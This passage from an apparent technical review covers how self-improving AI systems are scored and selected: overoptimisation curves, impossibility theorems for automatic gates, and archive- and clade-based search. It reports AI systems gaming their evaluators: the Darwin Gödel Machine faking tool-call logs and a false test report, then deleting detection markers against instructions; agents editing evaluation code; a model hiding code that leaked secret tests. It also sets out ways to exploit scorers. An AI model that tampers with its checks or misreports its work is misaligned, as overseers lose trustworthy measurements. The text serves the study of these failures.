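| 200 billion | 5.0 | 2.50 |

With a worse proxy, for which b = 0.25, the peak comes at about 150 answers.

Selection adds up over the rounds, so a loop can reach the peak much sooner than one large selection can. Keeping the best of ten candidates adds 1.4 units of KL divergence per round, measured against a loop that chooses at random. The peak at d = 5 corresponds to 25 units, or about 18 rounds. Gao, Schulman and Hilton did not fit their curve to such loops, so this calculation shows only that modest selection in each round can add up to very strong selection overall.

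The term ad can be read as the gain from a perfect scorer, and −bd² as the harm from errors in the proxy, which grows faster. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that if true rewards follow a bell curve, even a perfect scorer can gain at most √(2 ln n) standard deviations from n answers, which is 3.0 for 100 answers and 5.3 for a million. This limit grows at nearly the same rate as ad.

The tail results seem to conflict with this curve. If reward models have light tails, as Kwa and colleagues found, independent errors should not make the true reward fall. They suggest that the errors in those experiments depended on quality, because answers with large errors may have features that the true reward penalises.

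Later work confirms that true reward can fall as selection continues, but has revised the formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a model directly on human preferences without a separate reward model. The curve d(a − b ln d) fitted the results well, but a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well, so the exact shape can't be determined from those data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived a new law that depends on how much preference data the proxy learned from. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. Their law explained 97% to 99% of the variation, more than the alternatives they tried, and held for both best-of-n and another optimisation method.

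Other recent work finds that true reward does not always fall. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answers and the highest-scoring incorrect ones. Its theory predicts four patterns, including steady improvement and reward hacking, in which the score rises while the answers get worse. Its experiments support this classification.

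For example, suppose half of all answers are correct and a judge's scores are normally distributed. Correct answers score 2 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, while incorrect answers score 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. Among answers that score above 2, 76% are correct. The share falls to 50% above 4 and to only 2% above 6. The judge rates correct answers higher on average, but its scores for incorrect answers vary more, so strong selection picks mostly incorrect answers that the judge has greatly overrated.

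Designers can respond by selecting less strongly. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* proposes a rule that uses only the scores to estimate when further sampling becomes risky. The rule works only if the scores separate correct from incorrect answers. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) analyses a softer selection method that favours high scores but doesn't always take the highest. Its bounds suggest that taking the highest is better if the scores are accurate, and that an intermediate selection strength is better if they are not.

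### Drift under a time limit

In these models, the error is a property of finished candidates. It can also build up over successive updates, as on the time-limited benchmark of Moser and colleagues, where each update speeds up one task and makes the program fail another. The table shows how the bias changes in a version with 20 tasks.

| Round | Fast correct answers | Slow correct answers | Failures | Measured score | True score | Bias |
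|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | −20 |
| 1 | 1 | 18 | 1 | 1 | 19 | −18 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 15 | −10 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Each update raises the bias by 2 points and lowers the true score by 1, so the measured score rises by 1. By the end, the program solves only half as many tasks as it did at the start, but the bias is zero, so a designer who checked the benchmark's accuracy only on the final version would find no error.

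The harm comes from the link between error and quality, since every update that raises the bias also removes a correct answer. A heavy tail is not the cause, because the benchmark has a maximum score of 20.

Moser and colleagues recommend occasional longer evaluations. How well these protect the loop depends on how often it can run them. Suppose the usual limit is 10 minutes per task and the slow answers take an hour. A routine evaluation then needs up to 200 minutes of computing and a long one about 1,200. If every fifth evaluation is long, the average computing time doubles to 400 minutes. The first long evaluation after the start shows that the true score has fallen from 20 to 15, and the designers can return to the original program. If every second evaluation is long, they would lose at most 2 tasks before noticing, but the average would be 700 minutes.

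This works only if the long limit is long enough to show the loss. If some correct answers took two hours, a loop could stop producing them without affecting either score. Moser and colleagues also leave open how fast the true score could fall if the improver adapted to the schedule of long evaluations.

### How well the score must agree with the goal

Real loops have both bias and noise. *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (Chojecki, 2025) combines them in a condition for systems that improve by small changes to their weights. The ideal step moves in the direction in which the true score rises fastest. The actual update consists of ρ times this ideal step, noise from the system's own attempts, noise from the judge, and a systematic error. The number ρ, at most 1, measures how well the internal score agrees with the true one.

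A step helps on average if

ρ > (ηL/2) × (ρ² + g + v)

where η is the step size and L limits how sharply the true score can curve. The letters g and v stand for the variance of the two kinds of noise, relative to the squared length of the ideal step. The left side represents the expected progress in the right direction. The right side represents the expected loss from overshooting and from random movement on a curved surface.

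If ηL is 0.1 and both kinds of noise have a relative variance of 5, ρ must be above 0.51. Removing the judge's noise or halving the step size would lower this threshold to 0.25, though smaller steps also slow progress. Chojecki proves that averaging M independent judges divides the judge's noise variance by M, so ten judges would lower the threshold to 0.28. However, the proof assumes that each judge's errors average to zero. If all ten judges prefer long answers, averaging them leaves that preference unchanged.

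The proof of the main condition uses a small-step approximation and assumes that the noise is unrelated to the ideal direction and that the systematic error is negligible. Assuming negligible systematic error excludes much of the problem in this section, because the theorem then covers scores that weaken the push towards the goal but not scores that add a steady push towards something else, such as length. Over 100 steps, a constant bias moves the system 100 times as far as it does in one step, while independent noise moves it about 10 times as far.

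Chojecki also expects ρ to fall as the system exploits its internal score, and to fall faster with larger updates. He calls this part heuristic, meaning plausible but unproven. If ρ began at 0.9 and lost 0.01 per step, it would fall below the threshold of 0.51 after about 40 steps. The system might still improve below the threshold, but the theorem would no longer guarantee it. Chojecki recommends renewing the score regularly, for instance with new human data or a stronger judge.

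### Whether selection needs a limit

Maier, Maier and David argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) that no training process can fully remove the gap between what designers want and what a system does. A gap would remain even with a perfect objective, because the system has limited capacity, learns from limited data, and stops before it reaches the best solution. The objective is also imperfect, because human preferences are too vague and context-dependent for anyone to write down completely.

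From the tail results, Maier and colleagues argue that designers can rule out the strong form of Goodhart's law only if they know that the error has a lighter tail than the goal. Nobody can measure the error's tail without a formula for the goal. For a general-purpose system, the error can also grow in the many respects that the score ignores. Maier and colleagues conclude that harm from continued optimisation is a plausible default, that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that developers should therefore set a limit. This could mean stopping early with a safety margin or restricting the system's capacity.

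The first step of this argument is convincing, but a gap between the score and the goal does not by itself imply harm. When errors are independent and normally distributed, selection keeps raising quality even if only a tenth of each measured gain is real. AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, improved far beyond human level because the rules determine who has won, so its score was almost identical to its goal. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the tail theorems cover only particular families of distributions. Not knowing which family applies is a reason for caution, but it doesn't make the harmful case the most likely.

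The claim that nobody can locate the breaking point is strongest for goals whose results nobody can check. Aouad and colleagues could fit a curve because they had a gold model to compare with. When tasks are checkable, developers can audit the results and return to an earlier version of the system if they get worse. Neither option exists for a goal such as good advice on a difficult personal decision, unless people's later judgements provide a usable check. Returning to an earlier version may also be impossible if the system has already caused irreversible harm or if it resists correction, as Maier and colleagues expect highly capable agents to do.

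A limit on selection can be justified even if harm is unlikely, because stopping early may sacrifice little quality. In the table of error types, stopping at the top 10% instead of the top one in a million lowers average quality by 0.08 if the errors are normal, but avoids a loss of 0.39 if they follow a power law.

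## Changes that exploit the scorer

The candidates described so far gained from a flawed score by accident, as when an edit made the answers longer and the judge happened to favour length. Other changes raise the score because they target the scorer. Suppose the software agent's improver reads the checker's logs, finds that a repair passes whenever the error message disappears, and adds a standing instruction to suppress error messages. The same flaw in the checker, which used to affect a few tasks, now affects all of them.

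Accidental gains seldom exceed a few points. A change that targets the scorer can raise the score to its maximum in one round, and a statistical gate will accept it sooner than a real improvement. If the incumbent passes 60% of its tasks and an exploit makes the candidate pass all of them, every task on which their results differ favors the candidate, and PACE would accept it after about 20 tasks. In the earlier example, a real gain of 2 points needed about 1,500 tasks, even with a well-chosen bet.

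Designers often can't tell whether an improver meant to exploit the scorer or was just tidying code. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) therefore defines tampering by an edit's effect. It compares the code before and after the edit to check whether the edit breaks a condition that a valid result depends on, such as the recorded score matching the measured one. An edit can thus count as tampering even if the improver didn't intend it and the candidate gained nothing.

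### Ways to raise a score without improving

A candidate can satisfy the test without doing the task. For example, a program that should sort any list could recognise the ten lists in the test and print stored answers. The scorer works correctly in this case, but passing the test no longer shows that the program can sort.

A candidate can also remove the evidence that the scorer relies on. If the scorer counts error messages in a log, a candidate that stops logging its errors gets a perfect score, however many errors it makes.

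The most direct way to exploit a scorer is to edit the score function. In an example from Wang, Zhang and Shao, most of a long code change is harmless, but two lines replace the measured accuracy with 1.0 before the program saves it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that when agents modify their own evaluators, the reported gains may reflect the changed tests rather than better behaviour.

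A defence against one method may do nothing against another. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) had agents improve a machine-learning model in a folder that also contained the evaluation code and the test answers. In one part of the study, scripted attacks tried both to edit the evaluation code and to read the test answers during training. Without protection, both attacks succeeded in all 240 runs. Scoring with a protected copy of the code outside the folder made the edits harmless, but the attacker could still read the answers. Blocking access to the answers stopped the attacker from reading them but left the edits effective. Only the two defences together stopped both attacks.

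A self-improvement loop can be interfered with in more places than a single test can. Wang, Zhang and Shao distinguish between the code for running a version, evaluating it, selecting versions, recording the results and passing material to later rounds. An edit to any of these can distort the comparison between versions, and later versions inherit the edit. For example, if a version saves a false score of 100%, the greedy gate will keep that version even if every later candidate is better, because none can score higher.

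### The Darwin Gödel Machine's missing markers

One well-documented exploit occurred in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) that the agent's language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tended to invent tool use when its input became very long. It wrote a command and a made-up result as ordinary text instead of running a program's tests. In one log, it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none. Sakana AI, which co-developed the system, writes in its summary, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, that the invented logs then became part of the model's input, and the model later treated its code as tested.

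Zhang and colleagues set the system the goal of fixing this problem and designed a score for it:

1. Whenever the agent really used a tool, its code wrote special markers into the log.
2. The scorer searched the model's own text for these markers. If they appeared there, the model had imitated a tool call without making one.
3. Each of three programming tasks earned up to 1 point for a log without invented tool use. A task with no invented tool use could earn up to 1 more point if the model used tools in all its calls.
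4. The final score was the average over the three tasks, so the maximum was 2.

The system ran for 150 rounds. One version scored 1.67 without any exploit that Zhang and colleagues could find. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool calls and tried several remedies, such as deleting invented calls from the model's text. Another version reached a perfect 2.0 after two modifications. It had removed the markers from the log, despite an instruction not to change them, and recorded tool calls in a different format. This left no markers for the scorer to find but did not solve the underlying problem.

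The score could not reveal this, because the exploit scored higher than the honest version. A greedy gate would have kept the exploit. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of versions and chooses which to modify roughly in proportion to their scores, so it would also have favoured building on the exploit. Sakana AI attributes the discovery to this archive, which includes a traceable record of every change. People could look up the edit behind the perfect score and see that it had disabled the detection.

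Zhang and colleagues had already hidden the checking functions from the agent while it modified itself, because exploits were more frequent when it could see them. But the agent could still edit the code that wrote the markers. Testing on 300 tasks instead of three would not have helped, since the markers would have been missing from every log. Although the effect on the score was the same, the edit may have been a careless reorganisation rather than a deliberate attack, since a comment in the new code describes it as a switch to a structured format.

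### How common exploits are

One version in one run doesn't show how often self-improving systems exploit their scores. Wang, Zhang and Shao looked for tampering more widely by having a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, read the published code changes of five such systems. The model flagged at least one case in 63% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's rounds and in 74% of those of Hyperagents, the system that can also edit its improver. The rates for the other three ranged from 18% to 85%. But Sakana AI reports that, apart from the exploits in the tool-use experiment, its own reviews of the Darwin Gödel Machine's changes found only attempts to improve coding.

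Part of this difference comes from the definition, because Wang, Zhang and Shao also count failures such as incomplete or wrongly attributed records, which need not raise the score. The auditing model also makes mistakes. When the researchers planted harmful and harmless edits in real code changes, it located 75% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. If a round contained ten harmless edits and the same error rate applied to each, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 48%. Ordinary edits may cause fewer false alarms, because the planted harmless edits closely resembled the harmful ones. Even so, the audit is more useful for choosing which edits humans should review than for estimating how often these systems tamper.

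In another part of their study, Atinafu and Cohen tested agents that worked on a task but did not modify themselves. They asked the agents, which were built on two small language models, to improve a performance measure, and did not suggest cheating. About half of the runs included an edit to the evaluation code, and none included an attempt to read the test answers. They counted any edit to that code as attempted tampering, whatever its purpose. The rate was one half for both models, and two agent designs each accounted for half of the runs, so one design may have produced all the edits. Scoring with protected code prevented the edits from affecting the result but made the runs about 25% to 31% longer.

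Exploits also make it harder to measure the most capable models. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that it completes half the time. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. It detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. For instance, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about a task's secret tests.

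The estimate depends mainly on how METR scores these attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although both come from the same runs. Counting cheating as success mixes the ability to do the task with the ability to beat the scorer. Counting it as failure may underrate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead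 of its competitors.

Even the lowest estimate relies on people to find the cheating. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers then decide whether to rescore them. Any cheating they miss still counts as success. Without such a review, a self-improvement loop would count an increase in successful cheating as improved ability.

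The scorer itself can also become a target. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face, in a case that also did not involve self-modification. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) concludes that the agents seemed to want mainly to understand how a scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

### Why no automatic gate is always right

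Designers can block the exploits they know about, but the first theorem of Moser and colleagues, mentioned earlier, shows that no automatic gate can be right about every possible candidate. The proof uses a simple goal, in which a program's true score is 1 if it eventually stops and prints 1, and 0 otherwise. The incumbent prints 0, so it scores 0. The gate is a program that reads the incumbent and a candidate and always answers "accept" or "reject". To be right every time, it must accept every candidate that scores 1 and reject all others.

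For any such gate, Moser and colleagues construct a candidate that proves it wrong:

1. The candidate contains the gate's code and can obtain a copy of its own text.
2. It runs the gate on the incumbent and itself. Since the gate always gives an answer, this step always ends.
3. If the answer is "accept", the candidate prints 0. If the answer is "reject", it prints 1.
4. If the gate accepts the candidate, the candidate's score is therefore 0, and the gate has accepted a useless change.
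5. If the gate rejects the candidate, its score is 1, and the gate has missed a real improvement.

Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about computation, guarantees that a program can obtain its own text and use it in any calculation. Programmers have long written programs that print their own source code, for example. The candidate works out in advance what the gate will decide, rather than changing its behaviour after the decision. Its output is therefore fixed from the start, and the gate's decision about it is wrong.

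The argument works for any true score that depends only on what a program does, as long as two programs score differently. The candidate then imitates the lower-scoring program if the gate accepts the candidate, and the higher-scoring one if the gate rejects it.

Rice's theorem (1953) already implied that no program can answer such questions for all other programs. Moser and colleagues add an explicit example, a candidate that defeats the gate by consulting it, and they regard this as the formal counterpart of hacking an evaluator. In practice, an improver may not have the gate's code, but it can learn to predict the gate's decisions by querying it, reading its comments or observing which candidates it accepted.

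### Searching, randomising and hiding the gate

Moser and colleagues also prove that no program can reliably find a real improvement in every list of proposals that contains one, even if it can read the code that generates the list. This holds although returning one improvement might seem easier than judging every candidate.

The proof uses a list that starts with a special candidate, followed only by copies of the incumbent. The candidate runs the search program on this list and prints 0 if the search returns the candidate, or 1 if it does not. If the search returns the candidate, it has returned a program that is no better than the incumbent. If it does not, the candidate scores 1 and is an improvement, which the search has missed by returning either nothing or a copy of the incumbent.

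A gate could toss coins to make its decisions unpredictable, but it still couldn't accept every real improvement with a probability of at least two thirds and every other candidate with a probability of at most one third. Suppose a gate could do this with ten coin tosses. Another program could then run it on all 1,024 possible sequences, calculate the exact probability of acceptance, and accept the candidate if that probability is at least one half. This program would always be right without using randomness, and the first theorem shows that no such program exists. The same argument covers a gate whose number of tosses varies, as long as it stops on every possible sequence.

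Hiding the gate's code has a similar limitation. An improver without the code can't carry out the construction directly, so secrecy may stop a particular exploit. But the candidate that the gate gets wrong still exists, and an improver might find it by chance or by learning from the gate's decisions. The theorem also applies to a gate that changes its behaviour with experience, because for each state the gate can be in, there is a candidate that it gets wrong in that state.

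### What time limits restore

The proofs depend on candidates having no limit on their running time. Moser and colleagues show that a reliable search becomes possible with limits on each candidate's running time, the number of candidates and the time taken to generate each one.

Suppose the loop considers 50 candidates and gives each one 10 minutes. The search program tests the incumbent, then the candidates in turn, and returns the first candidate that scores higher than the incumbent within the time limit. The search always ends. If any of the 50 scores higher, the search finds one, as long as the improver generates all 50 in time.

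The self-referring candidate no longer causes trouble, because it can't run the whole search within its own 10 minutes and so scores 0. The limits can differ between rounds, as long as the search program can calculate them in advance.

The guarantee covers only the score under those limits, so a sequence of correctly accepted updates can still lower the true score, as in the earlier example of drift. It would not have stopped the Darwin Gödel Machine's exploit, because that version finished in time and scored higher under the test's rules. The theorem also assumes that a candidate can't alter the search program or the score function, so designers have to enforce that separately.

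The same approach works for agents that interact with an environment, but it needs more assumptions. Moser and colleagues require a fixed number of steps, a limit on the agent's computing time at each step, and finite sets of possible actions and observations. The search program must also be able to calculate every probability and reward as an exact fraction. If it can only approximate them, it may be unable to determine whether two nearly equal scores differ. It could then accept a candidate only when the approximate lead exceeds the possible error, and would miss smaller improvements.

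### Gates that are never wrong but miss improvements

The impossibility theorems describe a worst case, and none of the exploits reported above required a program that runs the gate on itself. In practice, weak protection of the scorer is probably a more urgent problem than self-reference.

The theorems also apply only to fully automatic gates. A gate that consults a person is not a program in the sense the proofs require, so the theorems don't restrict it. Human reviewers could still misjudge some candidates.

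The first theorem rules out a gate that both never accepts a useless change and never misses an improvement. A gate can easily meet the first condition alone by rejecting every change, or the second alone by accepting every change. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine uses a more practical one-sided gate, which accepts a change only if there is a proof that it is an improvement. If the proof system proves only true statements, this gate never accepts a candidate that is worse by the score the proof refers to.

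Such a gate must reject the self-referring candidate, because accepting it would make it useless. The candidate then prints 1, and the gate has missed a real improvement. Moser and colleagues show that every gate of this kind misses infinitely many improvements. In outline, the argument compares two lists:

1. A computer can list every pair of incumbent and candidate that the gate could accept, by going through all possible proofs one after another.
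2. No computer can list every pair in which the candidate really is better. To do so, it would have to identify every incumbent that never prints 1, including those that run forever. That would solve the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops, which no program can answer in general.
3. The list of provable improvements must therefore leave out some real ones. If it left out only finitely many, a programmer could add them by hand and complete the list, which contradicts step 2.

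Designers can reduce the number of missed improvements by restricting what the improver may change. If the improver may only choose among a fixed set of settings whose effects the gate can calculate, the gate can check every case exactly. However, the system then loses any improvement that those settings do not allow. Moser and colleagues mention other restrictions, such as giving the gate more computing power than the improver or preventing the improver from learning about the gate. It is still unknown which restrictions restore which guarantees.

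## Scores that measure present skill instead of the ability to improve

Even a test with no noise, bias or exploitable flaws can mislead a self-improving AI, because the version that performs best today may produce poor successors.

### How a greedy gate discards the better ancestor

In the earlier example, version A solves 70% of all tasks and version B solves 65%. Suppose one in ten of A's self-modifications adds 1 point and the rest do nothing, while half of B's add 2 points. Each version's descendants inherit its skill at self-modification.

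| Further rounds | Average score of A's line | Average score of B's line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 65 |
| 5 | 70.5 | 70 |
| 6 | 70.6 | 71 |
| 20 | 72 | 85 |

The greedy gate discards B, which leaves the loop 13 points worse off after 20 rounds than if it had kept B. A statistical gate would also reject B, and a larger test would increase the statistical confidence of that rejection. But if only five rounds remain, rejecting B is the right decision. The value of a version therefore depends on how long the loop will run, which a test of present skill doesn't take into account.

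### The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive

One remedy is to stop discarding low scorers. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps every version that runs and can still edit code, and in each round it samples the versions to modify from this archive. Zhang and colleagues give each version a weight of

1/(1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where s is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. The first factor favours high scorers, and the second favours versions that the system has not yet modified much. In the example, A and B would have weights of 0.88 and 0.82 before either had children, so the system would choose B almost half the time. Even a version that solves only 20% of tasks has about the same weight as one that solves 50% and already has nine children.

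Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on SWE-bench, a set of real faults in public Python projects, and on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. They compared it with three simpler designs:

| Design | Version it modifies | SWE-bench (%) | Polyglot (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | – | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | Sampled from the archive | 50.0 | 38.0 |
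| Greedy | The highest scorer so far | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| No archive | The latest version that can still edit code | 23.0 | 14.0 |
| Fixed improver | Sampled from the archive, but the initial agent writes every change | 39.0 | 28.0 |

The greedy run is the fairest test of the archive. The run without an archive did far worse, but it also lacked a performance gate, since it built on each new working version regardless of score. On SWE-bench, two ancestors of the best agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A greedy gate would have rejected both, although a run with that gate might still have produced a good agent another way.

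These comparisons have some weaknesses. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but Zhang and colleagues give no such figures for the other designs. On SWE-bench, the full system cost about $22,000 per run, while the runs without an archive or with a fixed improver cost about $10,000 each. The Polyglot scores in the table also come from only 50 tasks. The best agent solved 30.7% of the whole benchmark, compared with 14.2% for the initial agent, so the gain shrank from 24 points to 16.5. Part of the original gain probably came from the winner's curse.

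Much of the improvement carried over to other settings. The best SWE-bench agent solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, about twice the initial agent's share. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the best SWE-bench agent's language model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the initial agent with the same model. But the best Polyglot agent beat the initial agent by only 1.2 or 1.3 points on Polyglot when both used a different model.

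The archive keeps versions like B but does not identify them. The sampling formula still favours present skill, and it includes the number of children a version has but not how well they perform. Zhang and colleagues assume that a better coding score means a better self-improver, because editing its own code is itself a coding task. Some evidence supports this assumption. On SWE-bench, 51.3% of the full system's new versions could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the initial agent wrote every change.

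*Hyperagents*, which shares some of its authors with the Darwin Gödel Machine, argues that the assumption is unlikely to hold outside coding. An agent that learned to write better poetry would not necessarily get better at changing its own program. In one experiment, systems that had improved themselves on paper review and robotics tasks then created agents to grade Olympiad-level mathematics. Nearly all of the benefit came from the part that modifies agents rather than the part that does the tasks.

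### How well present skill predicts later progress

In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found only a weak link between present skill and later progress, even in coding. They call a version's potential for self-improvement its metaproductivity, and they call the gap between this potential and its test results the metaproductivity–performance mismatch. To address the mismatch, they judge a version by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants.

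To measure the mismatch, they ran three search methods and recorded the highest success rate among each version's descendants. They then calculated how closely this rate correlated with the figure the method used to judge the version. One of the methods, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), always modifies its best version so far.

| Search method | Figure used to judge a version | Correlation on 60 SWE-bench tasks | Correlation on Polyglot |
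|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | Its own score | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own score | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Pooled results of its clade | 0.78 | 0.63 |

A version's own score accounts for only about 8% to 20% of the variation in its best descendant's performance (the squared correlation), while the pooled results account for 39% to 61%. To avoid predicting a result from itself, Wang and colleagues left out the version's own results and those of the branch containing its best descendant.

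The correlations in the table give more weight to versions with more test results. Without this weighting, the correlation for the pooled results is 0.51 on SWE-bench, not far above SICA's 0.44, and 0.87 on Polyglot. Each correlation comes from the versions its own method created, so the table doesn't compare the three predictors on the same versions. An ancestor and its child often share the same best descendant, so the data contain fewer independent cases than versions. The evidence that present skill is a poor guide is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact size of the clades' advantage.

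### Clade metaproductivity and the Gödel machine

The clade metaproductivity (CMP) of a version is the expected true score of the best version in its clade when the search has used up its budget:

CMP(a) = E[max U(a′)]

The maximum is taken over every version a′ that will be in a's clade at the end, and U(a′) is the share of tasks that a′ solves on average. This form assumes that the search can identify the best version. Otherwise, CMP uses the version that the search would select from the clade. If the loop in the example spent 20 further rounds on one clade, A's CMP would be 72 and B's would be 85. With five rounds, they would be 70.5 and 70.

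CMP measures how far a clade will get with a fixed budget, whereas Wang's consistent score counts the rounds needed to reach the best program.

Wang and colleagues prove that a system with exact CMP values could make the same decisions as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine in a simplified setting:

1. Only the final agent's score on the tasks matters, not anything the system earns along the way.
2. Tests are repeatable, so an agent's expected result on a task doesn't depend on when the test takes place or what happened before.
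3. The search for proofs uses none of the budget, and each self-modification uses exactly one unit.

The budget is also finite and known, and the machine's axioms fully describe the utility function. In each round, the machine chooses whether to modify a parent or its child next. It can't return to earlier versions, so the final agent must come from the clade of the version it chooses. That version's CMP is therefore the expected score of the final agent. The machine accepts the child only if the child's CMP is higher than the parent's.

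The theorem explains why CMP is the right quantity to estimate, but it gives no guarantee for a system that has only an estimate. Knowing the exact CMP value would mean already knowing how the rest of the search will go, which is hard to predict. The theorem also covers only performance on the benchmark.

### How the Huxley-Gödel Machine searches

The Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates a version's CMP by dividing the number of tests its clade has passed by the number its clade has taken. Suppose versions A and B each have two children, and all six versions have taken 20 tests. A passed 14, and its children passed 14 and 13. B passed 13, and its children passed 15 and 16. B's own score is lower than A's, but its estimated CMP is higher, because its clade passed 44 of 60 tests (73%) and A's passed 41 of 60 (68%).

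The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new version on a batch of tasks as soon as it creates it. The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead chooses in each step between creating a version and testing an existing one on a single task:

1. *Create or test.* It creates a version if N^0.6 is at least the number of existing versions, where N is the number of tests so far. Otherwise, it runs a test. This rule allows about 16 versions after 100 tests and 55 after 800.
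2. *Which version to modify.* It uses Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing between uncertain options. For each version, it draws a random success rate from the range that the clade's results make plausible, and it modifies the version with the highest draw.
3. *Which version to test.* It does the same with each version's own results, so a version that fails its first few tasks soon stops using up tests.
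4. *Which version to return.* At the end, it compares cautious estimates, using the 1st percentile of each version's plausible success rates. A version that passed 5 of 5 tests has a cautious estimate of 46%, while one that passed 45 of 60 has an estimate of 60% and wins.

The random draws become less variable as the budget runs out. If A and B were the only candidates for modification, the machine would choose B about 72% of the time at the start of the search. With the same results but only a tenth of the budget left, it would choose B 97% of the time.

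CMP depends on the best version in a clade, while the estimate is an average over all the clade's test results. Step 3 reduces this difference by giving strong versions more tests. If B's better child had passed 64 of 80 tests instead of 16 of 20, its success rate would still be 80%, but the clade's average would rise from 73% to 77%.

### Results on SWE-bench

Wang and colleagues gave each of the three methods the same initial agent and up to 800 tests. The initial agent solved 40.0% of 60 SWE-bench tasks. The best agent from SICA solved 50.0%, the best from the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3%, and the best from the Huxley-Gödel Machine 56.7%. The last two differ by two tasks, which could easily be luck, and SICA ran into repeated errors after 360 tests. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used less than half as much computing time as the Darwin Gödel Machine (517 processor-hours versus 1,231). But this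 may be mainly because it can create and test versions in parallel, so it isn't evidence that clades are a better guide.

In a larger experiment, the Huxley-Gödel Machine ran 8,000 tests on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the subset that human reviewers checked. With GPT-5 mini as the language model, the agent's score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. Since the search had used these tasks to choose the agent, Wang and colleagues also tested it on SWE-bench Lite, which has 300 tasks, including 93 of the same ones.

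| Agent and language model | All 300 tasks (%) | Unseen tasks only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent, GPT-5 mini | 44.0 | 34.8 |
| Best agent found, GPT-5 mini | 49.0 | 40.1 |
| SWE-agent (designed by people), GPT-5 mini | 47.6 | 39.6 |
| Best agent found, GPT-5 | 57.3 | 48.8 |
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 56.7 | 48.3 |

The gain on unseen tasks was 5.3 points (11 more tasks out of 207), about two thirds of the gain on the tasks used in the search. If the two versions disagree on a fifth of the tasks, the standard error is about 3 points, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain. The lead over SWE-agent on unseen tasks is only one task with either pair of models.

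The agent also worked well with GPT-5, which the search had not used to test versions of the agent. But Wang and colleagues give no score for the initial agent with GPT-5, so the table doesn't show how much of the higher score comes from the improved agent rather than the stronger model.

### What the descendants' results leave out

The estimate covers only existing descendants, while CMP also depends on future ones. Suppose one version and both its children solve 70% of tasks, while another version solves 40% and its two children solve 60% each. If every version takes the same number of tests, the first clade averages 70% and the second 53%. The first clade scores higher, although only the second is improving, because the estimate still measures present skill, averaged over the clade.

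A version with no children has only its own results, so B must compete on present skill until it has its first child. Until then, more accurate testing makes the loop less likely to discover that B would produce better descendants. If B has passed 13 of 20 tests and A 14 of 20, Thompson sampling chooses B about 37% of the time. With 130 and 140 passes out of 200, it chooses B only 14% of the time.

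Young lineages can also look better than they are. When the machine runs many tests at once, easy tasks tend to finish first, so early results are too favourable. Wang and colleagues saw many agents pass their first ten tasks and then do much worse. The effect had almost disappeared after 50 tests, but with a budget of 800 tests, at most 16 of the roughly 55 versions can get 50 each.

Pooling reduces noise but not a bias that descendants inherit. Suppose two clades both have a true score of 60%, but the versions in one suppress error messages, which adds 4 points to their scores. If the measured scores are 60% and 64%, Thompson sampling picks the flawed clade 72% of the time with 100 tests per clade and more than 99% of the time with 2,000. The Darwin Gödel Machine's exploit would give a clade the same advantage, because descendants that inherited the missing markers would also get perfect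 scores.

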